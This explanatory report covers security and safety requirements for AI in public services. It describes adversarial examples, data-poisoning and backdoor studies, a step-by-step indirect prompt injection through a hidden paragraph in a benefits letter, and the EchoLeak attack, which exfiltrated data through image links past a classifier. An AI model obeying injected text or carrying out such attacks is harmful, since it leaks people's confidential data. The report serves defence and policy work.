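# Digital security and physical safety as requirements for AI in public services

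## Security, safety and public services: the terms

Governments require computer systems, and increasingly systems that use artificial intelligence (AI), to be digitally secure and physically safe. Digital security, or cybersecurity, is the protection of information and computer systems against attack. Physical safety is freedom from unacceptable risk that a system's physical effects will cause injury or damage. Public bodies need both because they now use AI to answer citizens and handle case files, and also to help run water, transport, energy and health services, where a bad output can injure someone.

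Digital security and physical safety developed as separate fields. Security specialists learned their methods on computer networks, and safety engineers learned theirs on railways, boilers and chemical plants. Each field has its own standards and its own way of approving a system for use. People in both fields mostly assumed that programmers would write software line by line. Much of today's AI is machine learning, software that takes its behaviour from patterns in data, and it is not obvious how much of either field's practice still applies.

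### Where the pairing comes from

The pairing of security and safety in AI policy goes back to the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It was adopted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly wealthy member countries. Principle 1.4 is headed "Robustness, security and safety". In the original wording, the OECD asked that AI systems be secure, function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse and other adverse conditions, and pose no "unreasonable safety risk". Safety risk was the only kind of risk that this sentence ruled out. Digital security appeared further down, in a list of risks to manage.

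Ministers closed that gap on 3 May 2024, when they changed the phrase to "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". They also added a demand for mechanisms that let people override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The Recommendation is not legally binding; the OECD describes such texts as political commitments. Even so, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, support the principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, and the British government made "Safety, Security and Robustness" one of the five principles in its own framework for regulating AI.

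The principle does not define "robust", "secure" or "safe". The OECD's commentary, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, helps only a little. It explains robustness as the ability to withstand adverse conditions, including attacks, and refers to risks to "physical security" where an engineer would write "physical safety". It leaves governments to decide how far existing law, such as consumer protection, already settles which risks are unreasonable. Usable definitions have to come from the security and safety professions.

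### Why public services raise the stakes

Bank customers who distrust their bank's software can switch banks, but a benefits claimant has no competing office to apply to, and a household has only one water supply. Public bodies therefore face little competitive pressure to avoid careless systems. People also have to tell a benefits office about their income, health and living arrangements because the law makes the payment depend on this information, so those whose records leak had no real choice about sharing them.

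An outage can also do more harm in a public service. Patients may die if an ambulance control room fails for an afternoon, whereas a shop whose website fails for that long loses sales. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, a consultation that the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran until August 2024, raised the possibility of national security problems if services that rely on AI "were compromised or became unavailable". This does not make a public system more likely to fail than a private one, but it does mean that the people harmed by a failure had no say in taking the risk.

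### Three examples

Three invented systems will serve to test the definitions, here and later.

(a) A benefits assistant reads case files and claimants' letters, summarises them for caseworkers and drafts replies. It runs on a large language model, a machine-learning system that takes in text and produces text.

(b) A dosing model at a waterworks uses readings of flow, temperature and water quality to set a target chlorine dose, which it sends to the controller that drives the pump. The dose must be high enough to kill germs but not so high that it poisons the people who drink the water.

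(c) A ranking model in an ambulance control room scores each emergency call for urgency. Dispatchers see the calls in the model's order and send crews accordingly.

### Digital security

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* provides the most convenient set of definitions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued it on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure.

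CISA treats "security", "information security" and "cybersecurity" as one term for three properties of information and information systems. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those authorized to see it. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys it. Availability means that those who need the information or the system can access it reliably and in time. An outsider compromises confidentiality by tricking the benefits assistant into printing another claimant's file, integrity by slipping a false income figure into a file, and availability by flooding the assistant with junk letters until it stops working.

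Read literally, these definitions also cover accidents, such as putting a reply in the wrong envelope, which is an unauthorised disclosure. But the discipline of security is mainly concerned with attackers, and the narrower sense of the term, protection against attack, distinguishes it from safety.

### Hazard, risk and physical safety

CISA does not define "hazard". The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that the two main international standards bodies wrote for people who draft standards. It defines harm as injury, or damage to health, property or the environment, and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". By that definition, the chlorine in the storage tank is always a hazard. For a control system, it is more useful to reserve the word for a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as too much chlorine entering the supply, because a controller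 can prevent such a state.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on who is exposed, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of then avoiding or limiting the harm. An overdose at the water works carries little risk if an alarm detects it before the water leaves the site, but a high risk if it happens at night with the alarm off. CISA adopts a nearly identical measure, the probability of an event combined with the magnitude of its consequences, but does not consider fairness and bias.

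ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". It also warns in the guide that the public tends to misread "safe" as protected from every hazard, when some risk always remains. In the ambulance example, as long as calls outnumber crews, some patients will wait and a few will die under any ranking, human or automatic, so safety depends on whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Someone buying a power tool can decide that for themselves, but in a public service, officials accept the risk on behalf of people who cannot decline it.

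Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs, according to the International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of its standard IEC 61508 (IEC, 2022). In the IEC's example, a valve must open within two seconds of the pressure in a vessel reaching 2.6 bar, to keep the vessel from rupturing. This action is a safety function, and the standard defines four safety integrity levels that limit how often a safety function may fail.

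CISA states that "safety" on its own always means functional safety, which it explains as physical safety where computers control physical systems, such as dams, wastewater treatment and traffic. This definition works for guidance about AI in control rooms but is too narrow for general use. A corroded chlorine cylinder that leaks in a store room can injure a worker even if every control system on the site works correctly.

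### An opponent, or any cause

Security specialists assume an intelligent opponent, while safety engineers consider harm from any cause, and most of the causes they deal with are unintentional. The IEC, for example, sorts dangerous failures into random hardware failures, which come from wear, and systematic failures, which come from causes such as wrong specifications, software errors, human error, electromagnetic interference and faulty maintenance.

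The distinction between accident and attack affects how engineers estimate risk. Suppose a shut-off valve at the water works sticks about once in ten years. The engineers can fit a second valve of a different make, and if the two fail independently, the chance that both are stuck at once is tiny. But an attacker who has studied the works can disable both on the same night. Past frequency is a fair guide to wear but a poor one to attack, because attackers learn, share what they have learned and go for the weakest point. Three years without an incident are therefore decent evidence that a pump is reliable, but little help in predicting an attack that nobody has yet tried.

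Security and safety also cover different harms. A thief who copies ten thousand claimants' bank details causes a serious security failure without physically injuring anyone. Safety includes accidents that involve no attacker, such as when a worn sensor reads low and the dosing model adds too much chlorine, which can injure people across a town.

Some behaviour falls between the two. ISO/IEC require the people who draft safety standards to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, if word gets round that callers who mention chest pain move up the ambulance queue, people with a broken wrist may start to mention chest pain. These callers are not attackers, because they mean no harm, but they adapt to the model just as an attacker would. The failure rate that engineers measured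 before callers changed their behaviour then no longer holds.

DSIT calls cyber security an "essential precondition" for the safety of AI systems. This is true of systems that an attacker can reach, since anyone who can rewrite a water plant's target dose can poison the water. The OECD makes the same point about cars and home appliances that connect to a network. But a secure system can still be unsafe. A dosing model that nobody has ever attacked may still overdose because its training data included no summer drought. Security measures can also make a system less safe. Locking a console after three wrong passwords is good practice in an office, but in a control room during an overdose it keeps the operator from the stop button. The American standards institute NIST gives a rule for such cases in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023): "Any security measure that impairs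 safety is unacceptable."

### Information technology and operational technology

Information technology (IT) stores and processes information. NIST defines operational technology (OT) as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, or manage devices that do. They detect or directly cause physical changes by monitoring or controlling equipment and processes. CISA has adopted this definition. Industrial control systems are the usual example, but OT also includes fire control, building management and electronic door locks.

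IT and OT differ most clearly in how much disruption operators can tolerate. According to NIST, the main concerns in IT are the confidentiality and integrity of data, and a reboot or a short delay is usually acceptable. In OT, human safety comes first and protection of the process second. Responses must arrive on time, even a momentary stoppage may be unacceptable, and operators often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while control equipment lasts ten to fifteen and sometimes longer, so a water works may depend on machines that can no longer get security fixes and have no memory to spare for added protection. OT is also becoming less isolated as cheap standard networking replaces older proprietary links. NIST began revising its guide in January with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

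Engineers describe the relation between the two with the Purdue model, which arranges a site's devices and networks in levels by their distance from the physical process. The table uses CISA's version of the model and its examples of AI at each level.

| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and pumps | Readings serve as training data |
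| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process automatically | Compact models that spot anomalies or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and the systems behind them | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Records of past readings, management of the whole site | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office IT | Language models and AI agents (software that takes actions by itself), often on data exported from the plant |

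Predictive models mostly belong to levels 0 to 3 and language models to levels 4 and 5. The dosing model would be at level 1 if it ran inside the pump's controller, and at level 2 if it sent its target from the supervisory system. The benefits assistant is office IT and controls no physical plant. The scheme classifies the ambulance-ranking model the same way, which can be misleading.

### Harm without machinery

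The ranking model can contribute to physical harm even though it only displays an ordered list on a screen. It is not operational technology by NIST's definition, because it causes no direct physical change. A physical safety test that asked only whether a system "controls a physical process" would therefore raise no concern about the model. But if the model places a heart attack ninth in the queue and the dispatcher works down the list, the crew could arrive after forty minutes to find the patient dead. This would count as harm under ISO/IEC's definition, which includes injury and damage to health and does not require machinery to be involved.

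The IEC counts more systems as safety-related than CISA's examples suggest. Its list of typical safety-related systems includes "information-based decision support tools where erroneous results affect safety", which fairly describes the ranking model. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, raises an objection about ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices. The standard includes incorrect information among its example hazards, but the institute argues that information cannot injure anyone directly and is only a link in a chain of causes. The objection has some merit as a point about the word "hazard". In the ambulance case, the hazard is better described as a critically ill patient left without treatment, with the wrong ranking as one cause. The risk and the need to control it are the same under either description.

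The benefits assistant can put a person in physical danger even though it controls no machinery. Suppose a woman has fled a violent partner, and her new address is in her case file. The partner writes in about an old joint claim, and the assistant drafts a reply that quotes the address. This is an attack on confidentiality if he worded his letter to get that result and an accident if he did not, but the danger to her is the same.

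A better test is whether a wrong, missing or leaked output can lead to injury through steps that people or machines will predictably take. This test can cover too many cases. A benefits decision that wrongly stops a payment, for example, may leave someone without heating in January, which is also bad for health. ISO/IEC's components of risk help to sort such cases, especially the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. A claimant has days or weeks to appeal, and a caseworker can restore the payment, whereas the dispatcher has a minute and no second opinion. Nobody can undo the leak of an address once the wrong person has read it. Physical safety is therefore a matter of degree, and a public body has to trace how an output could lead to injury before it can tell how far safety is at stake.

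### Assurance

Assurance means both justified confidence that a system has a stated property and the work that produces that confidence. CISA uses the word in the title of one of its four principles but does not define it. The IEC expresses a similar idea in its aims for IEC 61508, which include giving users and regulators a means "to gain confidence when using computer-based technology".

ISO/IEC advise against using "safe" as a description and prefer words that name the objective, such as a "slip resistant" floor covering rather than a "safe" one. This advice suits AI well because nobody can check the claim that the ranking model is safe. An evaluator can, however, use records of past calls to measure how often the model puts a cardiac arrest below the top category, and whether it does so more often when the caller speaks poor English. For the benefits assistant, the claim has to cover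 letters written to make it fail. Correct handling of many honest letters is weak evidence that it will handle those correctly.

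## Robustness: behaviour under unfamiliar and hostile inputs

Engineers use "robustness" for three properties of a machine-learning model. The first, test accuracy, is the share of new cases the model gets right when they come from the same source as its training data. The second, tolerance of natural change, is how well the model performs when that source changes, for instance because a sensor wears, the weather worsens or a benefits office issues a new claim form. The third, adversarial robustness, is resistance to inputs that an attacker chooses to make the model fail.

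Developers can measure the ambulance-ranking model's test accuracy by setting aside a tenth of last year's calls and comparing the model's scores with what the crews found on arrival. A new epidemic would test its tolerance of natural change, and a caller who has learned which words move a call up the queue would test its adversarial robustness. The model could score 98% on last year's calls and still do badly in both situations, because last year's records include neither.

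### Natural change

Statisticians call a change in the source of the data a distribution shift, and drift is the loss of accuracy that follows as the world moves away from the training data. Sometimes the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. A drought brings warmer and murkier river water than any in the dosing model's training data, but the chemistry of chlorine doesn't change. The right answer can also change while the inputs look the same. If parliament raises the savings limit for a benefit, a letter that used to call for a refusal now calls for an award. Engineers can spot the drought by comparing this week's readings with the training data, but to spot the rule change they have to check the assistant's drafts against correct decisions.

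A low average error rate can hide this kind of weakness. Suppose the dosing model sets a wrong dose on 1% of ordinary days and 20% of drought days. If one test day in a hundred fell in a drought, the measured error rate would be 1.19%, which looks acceptable. In a ninety-day drought, the model would set a wrong dose on about eighteen days.

The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, but this gives attackers an opening. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen with detectors that watch industrial plants for cyberattacks. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant, because the plant's normal signals drift. An attacker who has corrupted some sensors before the retraining can teach the detector to treat false signals as normal, so it will miss the real attack later. A waterworks that never retrains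 its detector can expect it to get worse, but automatic retraining lets anyone who can reach the sensors influence what counts as normal.

### Why test accuracy is a poor guide to attacks

Test accuracy is an average over cases that turn up by chance, so it does not measure how a system performs when an attacker chooses the inputs. For example, a simple model might multiply each of 10,000 input values by a weight of +1 or −1, add up the results and decide by whether the total is positive. Random noise that moves every value up or down by 0.01 mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the total by about 1. An attacker who knows the weights can move every value by the same amount in the harmful direction and shift the total by 100.

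Modern networks are more complicated than this sum, but they have the same weakness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that image classifiers with high test accuracy are not robust to small changes chosen by an adversary. The adversary can usually cause a wrong answer with a change so slight that the picture looks the same to a person. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Keeping the model's internals secret gives only limited protection. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods that only submit inputs and look at the outputs typically need fewer than 1,000 tries, and examples made against one model often work against another.

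Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the American identity-checking service ID.me, which several state agencies used to screen unemployment claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. People wore masks or submitted deepfakes, or pictures and videos of somebody else. The figure does not show how many attempts succeeded, but US prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the face check, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment-benefit scheme. Researchers who examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain found 100 adversarial examples, most of them made by simple cropping, masking or blurring.

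### How NIST orders the attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2) is a voluntary taxonomy. It separates predictive systems, such as the dosing and ranking models, from generative ones, such as the benefits assistant. Within each group, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by when they happen and by what the attacker wants, knows and can control. The possible aims against predictive systems are to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong outputs or extract private information. These correspond closely to availability, integrity and confidentiality in ordinary security. The table gives the main classes of attack on predictive systems, with examples from the three invented services where they fit.

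| Attack | When | What the attacker controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In use | The input | A caller words a minor complaint so that the ranking model overrates it |
| Energy-latency attack | In use | Queries | Inputs that take unusually long to process slow a service down |
| Availability poisoning | Training | Some training data | The ranking model becomes worse on all calls |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | Some training data | The ranking model underrates calls from one address |
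| Backdoor poisoning | Training and use | Some training data and a later input | A model behaves normally until a secret trigger appears |
| Model poisoning | Training or supply | The model itself | A supplier's employee ships an altered dosing model |
| Privacy attack | In use | Queries | An outsider works out whether a person's record was in the training data |

For generative systems, the taxonomy adds prompt injection, in which the model follows text in its input as an instruction, against its operator's intention. It also adds the aim of misuse, which means getting round the restrictions a developer has put on a model.

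The taxonomy does not cover errors that no attacker caused, or conventional attacks on the computers that run a model. A public body that worked through every entry would therefore still have to test how its models handle droughts and new claim forms, and patch its servers.

Modern cryptography often uses algorithms that can be proved secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and that engineers mostly adopt a defence because it appears to work. One team got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another defeated thirteen published defences. A defence that has survived the known attacks may still fail against a new one.

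### Certified robustness

Some researchers responded by looking for guarantees, which required a precise definition of robustness. Under the standard definition, a model g is robust at an input x within distance r if g(x + δ) = g(x) for every change δ whose length is less than r. Length usually means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a photograph with brightness values from 0 to 255, scaled so that 255 counts as 1, a change of length 1 can turn one pixel from black to white or alter a thousand pixels by 8 of the original 255 steps each.

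Nobody can try every δ. Exact methods that search for a harmful change had not scaled beyond moderate-sized networks when Cohen and colleagues wrote. They developed the mathematics of an alternative, randomised smoothing, which treats the original model as a black box. The procedure is as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
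2. Run the original model on every copy.
3. Return the class that comes up most often.

Suppose that the most common class has probability p under this noise, and that all other classes share the rest. If p is more than one half, the answer of the smoothed model cannot change for any δ shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. With p = 0.6, R drops to about 0.13. With p = 0.5, there is no guarantee.

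The proof is based on the worst case for the original model. Of all the models that return the top class with probability p under the noise, the easiest to fool has a flat boundary between classes, perpendicular to the direction of the attack. If the attacker moves the input a distance d towards this boundary, the probability of the top class falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. This probability stays above one half, so the prediction doesn't change, as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

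In practice, engineers have to estimate p from a sample, and using a cautious estimate lowers the radius. If 990 of 1,000 noisy copies agree, an engineer who wants 99.9% confidence can only count on a p of about 0.976, which reduces R from 1.16 to about 0.99. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, and certifying each image from ImageNet, a large image collection, took 110 seconds. This is workable for testing before deployment but far too slow for a dispatcher handling a live call.

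The guarantee also reduces accuracy. More noise allows a larger radius but hides detail that the model uses. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the best smoothed model for a radius of 0.5 was right on 67% of unaltered images, and provably right on 49% under any change within that radius. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. A random guess would be right 0.1% of the time, so 12% is well above chance, but it is too low for a public service.

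### What a certificate leaves out

The definition measures how far an input is from the original, but people who use a system care whether the input's meaning has changed. Tilting a photograph of a road sign by a few degrees changes nearly every pixel, so the result is far from the original even though it shows the same sign. The wigs and masks in the unemployment frauds were also large changes, and no certificate with a radius of 1 would have covered them. For text, it is unclear what distance to use, because one cannot add a small amount of noise to a word. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack in which a chatbot refused a request that contained a forbidden word but answered the same request when the word was drawn with keyboard characters.

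A model can also fail by ignoring small changes that matter. A slight fall in the chlorine reading ought to change the dose, so a dosing model would be defective if its output stayed the same throughout a large radius around that reading. In addition, the formula above applies only to models that choose among classes. For a model that outputs a number, engineers would want a limit on how much the dose can change when a reading changes slightly.

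*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that the most common form of the method certifies a ball with the same radius in every direction. This poorly suits a waterworks where one sensor is accurate to within a fraction of a per cent and another drifts badly. Researchers have extended the method to regions of other shapes and have also published negative results about its limits.

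A certificate applies to one input and guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same within a certified radius, so a wrong answer can also be certified. An attacker can still disrupt the model inside that radius by making it abstain. The practical version of the method abstains when no class is clearly ahead, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary can make this happen at a high rate. In an ambulance control room, a model that repeatedly abstains from ranking calls is an availability failure, even if it gives no wrong answers.

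### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data rather than with inputs to the finished model. The most worrying form for a buyer is the backdoor, because the model behaves normally on every test that does not contain the attacker's trigger. A certificate for an ordinary input does not cover the version with the trigger if adding the trigger changes the input by more than the certified radius R.

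Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice, since the attacker needs some control over training. The documented cases mostly involve systems that kept learning from the public. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release on Twitter in 2016, after users had taught it to misbehave, and spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt its spam filter. A benefits office that retrained its assistant every month on incoming letters would take a similar risk. The attack would typically require more examples, however, because claimants would control only the letters, while caseworkers would write the replies that the assistant learns from.

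Large language models are more exposed to data poisoning because their developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. For years the assumption was that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data. This would make bigger models safer, since an attacker could not plausibly plant enough text to make up that percentage of a huge dataset.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the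 two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. Into each dataset they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to plant a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, and in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the success of a given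 number of poisoned ones.

One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The result undermines the idea that size protects a model, but it does not establish that 250 web pages could corrupt the products that governments buy. The largest model in the study was small by commercial standards, and the team put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters. Anthropic restricts the finding to simple backdoors that trigger "low-stakes behaviors". The team also did not test whether such a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

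### Later evidence and the prospects for detection

A follow-up study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of three models, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. It survived in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, this model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%.

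This experiment shows that a behaviour more dangerous than gibberish can survive a clean final stage of training, but it does not replicate the 250-document result. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data took about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. At 0.0005%, which is close to their quantity, the attack on the largest model still succeeded some of the time. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not show whether the required number of poisoned documents stays constant as datasets grow.

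Fine-tuning experiments suggest that the constant number does not always hold. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean data weakened the effect of 500 poisoned examples once each training step contained fewer than one of them on average. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the effect persisted even among 400,000 clean ones. Adding clean data can therefore work against a small attack, but an agency cannot rely on it without knowing the attack's size.

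It cannot rely on testing either. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean model 58.3%, and the poisoned agents almost never ran the command on requests without the trigger. Tools that look for poisoning directly do better than benchmarks, but not well enough to show that a model is clean. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an auditing method that wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, a tolerable rate. But it caught 61 to 64 of 108 poisoned models, depending on the run, even though the auditors already knew which task the attacker had targeted. When the method also had to find the task, it succeeded for 53 to 56 models, and for only a third of the models with the least poison.

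Cleaning the data before training has the same problem. According to Vassilev and colleagues, filters work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, and 0.00016% is a very small share. They also recommend controlling access to training data and recording where it came from. A benefits office can do both for its own case files, but it has to rely on the supplier's word for the underlying language model, which the supplier trained on much of the public web.

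## Prompt injection and the limits on what AI agents may do

Anyone who can write to a benefits office can attempt prompt injection by slipping an instruction into an AI model's input, whereas data poisoning requires some access to the model's training data. In the direct form of prompt injection, a user types the instruction into a chat. In the indirect form, an attacker plants it in material the model will read on somebody else's behalf, such as an email or a web page. The indirect form matters more for public services because they have to accept letters from everybody.

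### How a letter becomes an instruction

Suppose the benefits office has turned its assistant into an AI agent, with tools to search case files and send replies. An attack could then go as follows:

1. The attacker uploads a letter about a change of address. It contains an extra paragraph, in white type on a white page, asking for the bank details on another claimant's file.
2. The office's software extracts the text. The colour disappears, and the hidden paragraph now looks like the rest.
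3. The software joins the office's standing instructions, the caseworker's request to deal with the letter and the letter itself into one long sequence of tokens.
4. The model predicts the next token from everything in that sequence, over and over. If the hidden paragraph resembles requests that the model learned to carry out in training, the likeliest continuation may be a command to search for the other file.
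5. The surrounding software runs the command, because the assistant has permission to search every file, and the reply goes to the attacker.

The attacker has not broken into any computer. Developers can mark where the letter begins and ends, which helps, but the model has only been trained to ignore instructions between the marks and may still follow them.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

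Many security specialists recognise this pattern from SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A badly written program pastes the surname that a visitor types into a web form straight into an SQL command. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead, the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database treats the surname as data, whatever it contains.

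In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C argues that language models have no equivalent remedy. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the boundary between them. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, mark untrusted text or scan it for attacks, but all of these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

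He therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but in his view they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model. His claim is a judgement about current models, not a proof, and he says only that prompt injection "may never be" fully preventable.

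### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, showed that indirect injection can work against a commercial product. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack, which the security firm Aim Security discovered. The attacker sends an employee one email containing instructions worded as ordinary business text. When the employee later asks Copilot about internal matters, Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential material and puts details from that material into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software fetches the image automatically, and the request sends the details to the attacker.

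The attack did not require the employee to click on anything. Copilot could not send emails, but its access to files and the automatic loading of images were enough for the attack to work. The attack also got past a classifier designed to detect injected instructions and a filter that removed outside links.

Aim Security reported the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May and disclosed it in June. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Nobody is known to have used the flaw against customers.

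Few prompt injection attacks are known. Even so, Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that OWASP, a foundation that ranks software risks, still put prompt injection first in August 2026. The small number of known attacks is only mildly reassuring because an attack can be hard to notice. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen at most a broken image.

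### What a low success rate means

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for attacks as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent injection attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. A letter costs almost nothing to send, and an office that receives thousands a week may not notice 300 unusual ones.

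Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks on that 2025 model: 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula would have predicted 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The actual rates are probably lower because every attack the testers try fails on some tasks, while attacks on other tasks succeed quickly. The formula can also underestimate the risk, since an attacker can learn from each failure, and a wording that works in one office may work in every office that uses the same model.

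### The newest measurements

Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, launched a public tracker of model risks in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's results for prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes an earlier public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In total, 8,648 of the attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model.

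Other figures come from developers. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results that Anthropic published for its own and rival models. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cover OpenAI's tests of its own models.

| Model | Published in 2026 | Measure | Successful attacks | Source |
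|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | December | Within 15 attempts | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | December | Within 15 attempts | 94.3% | iAfrica |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | October | Overall rate | 2.9% | Cross |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | August | Average rate | 3.8% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | One attempt | 3.1% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | Within 15 attempts | 20.0% | Schneier |
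| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | Within 15 attempts | 2.0% | Schneier |

GPT-5.6 Sol can look fairly safe or unsafe, because the reported success rate of prompt injection attacks is 3.1% or 20.0% depending on how many attempts are allowed. A buyer therefore needs to know the number of attempts behind a figure. Success rates also depend on the setting. According to VentureBeat, no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

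Developers' documents often leave out such detail. VentureBeat compared documents available in spring 2026 and found that OpenAI gave a single score for prompt injection and Google gave none. Gray Swan's tracker helps fill the gap, although the company also does private evaluations for AI developers. It says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection even though Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

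### The argument for limiting an agent's reach

Those who want to restrict agents reason roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can rule out that an injected instruction will succeed.
2. The harm it can do is bounded by what the agent can reach.
3. So the operator must limit what the agent can reach.

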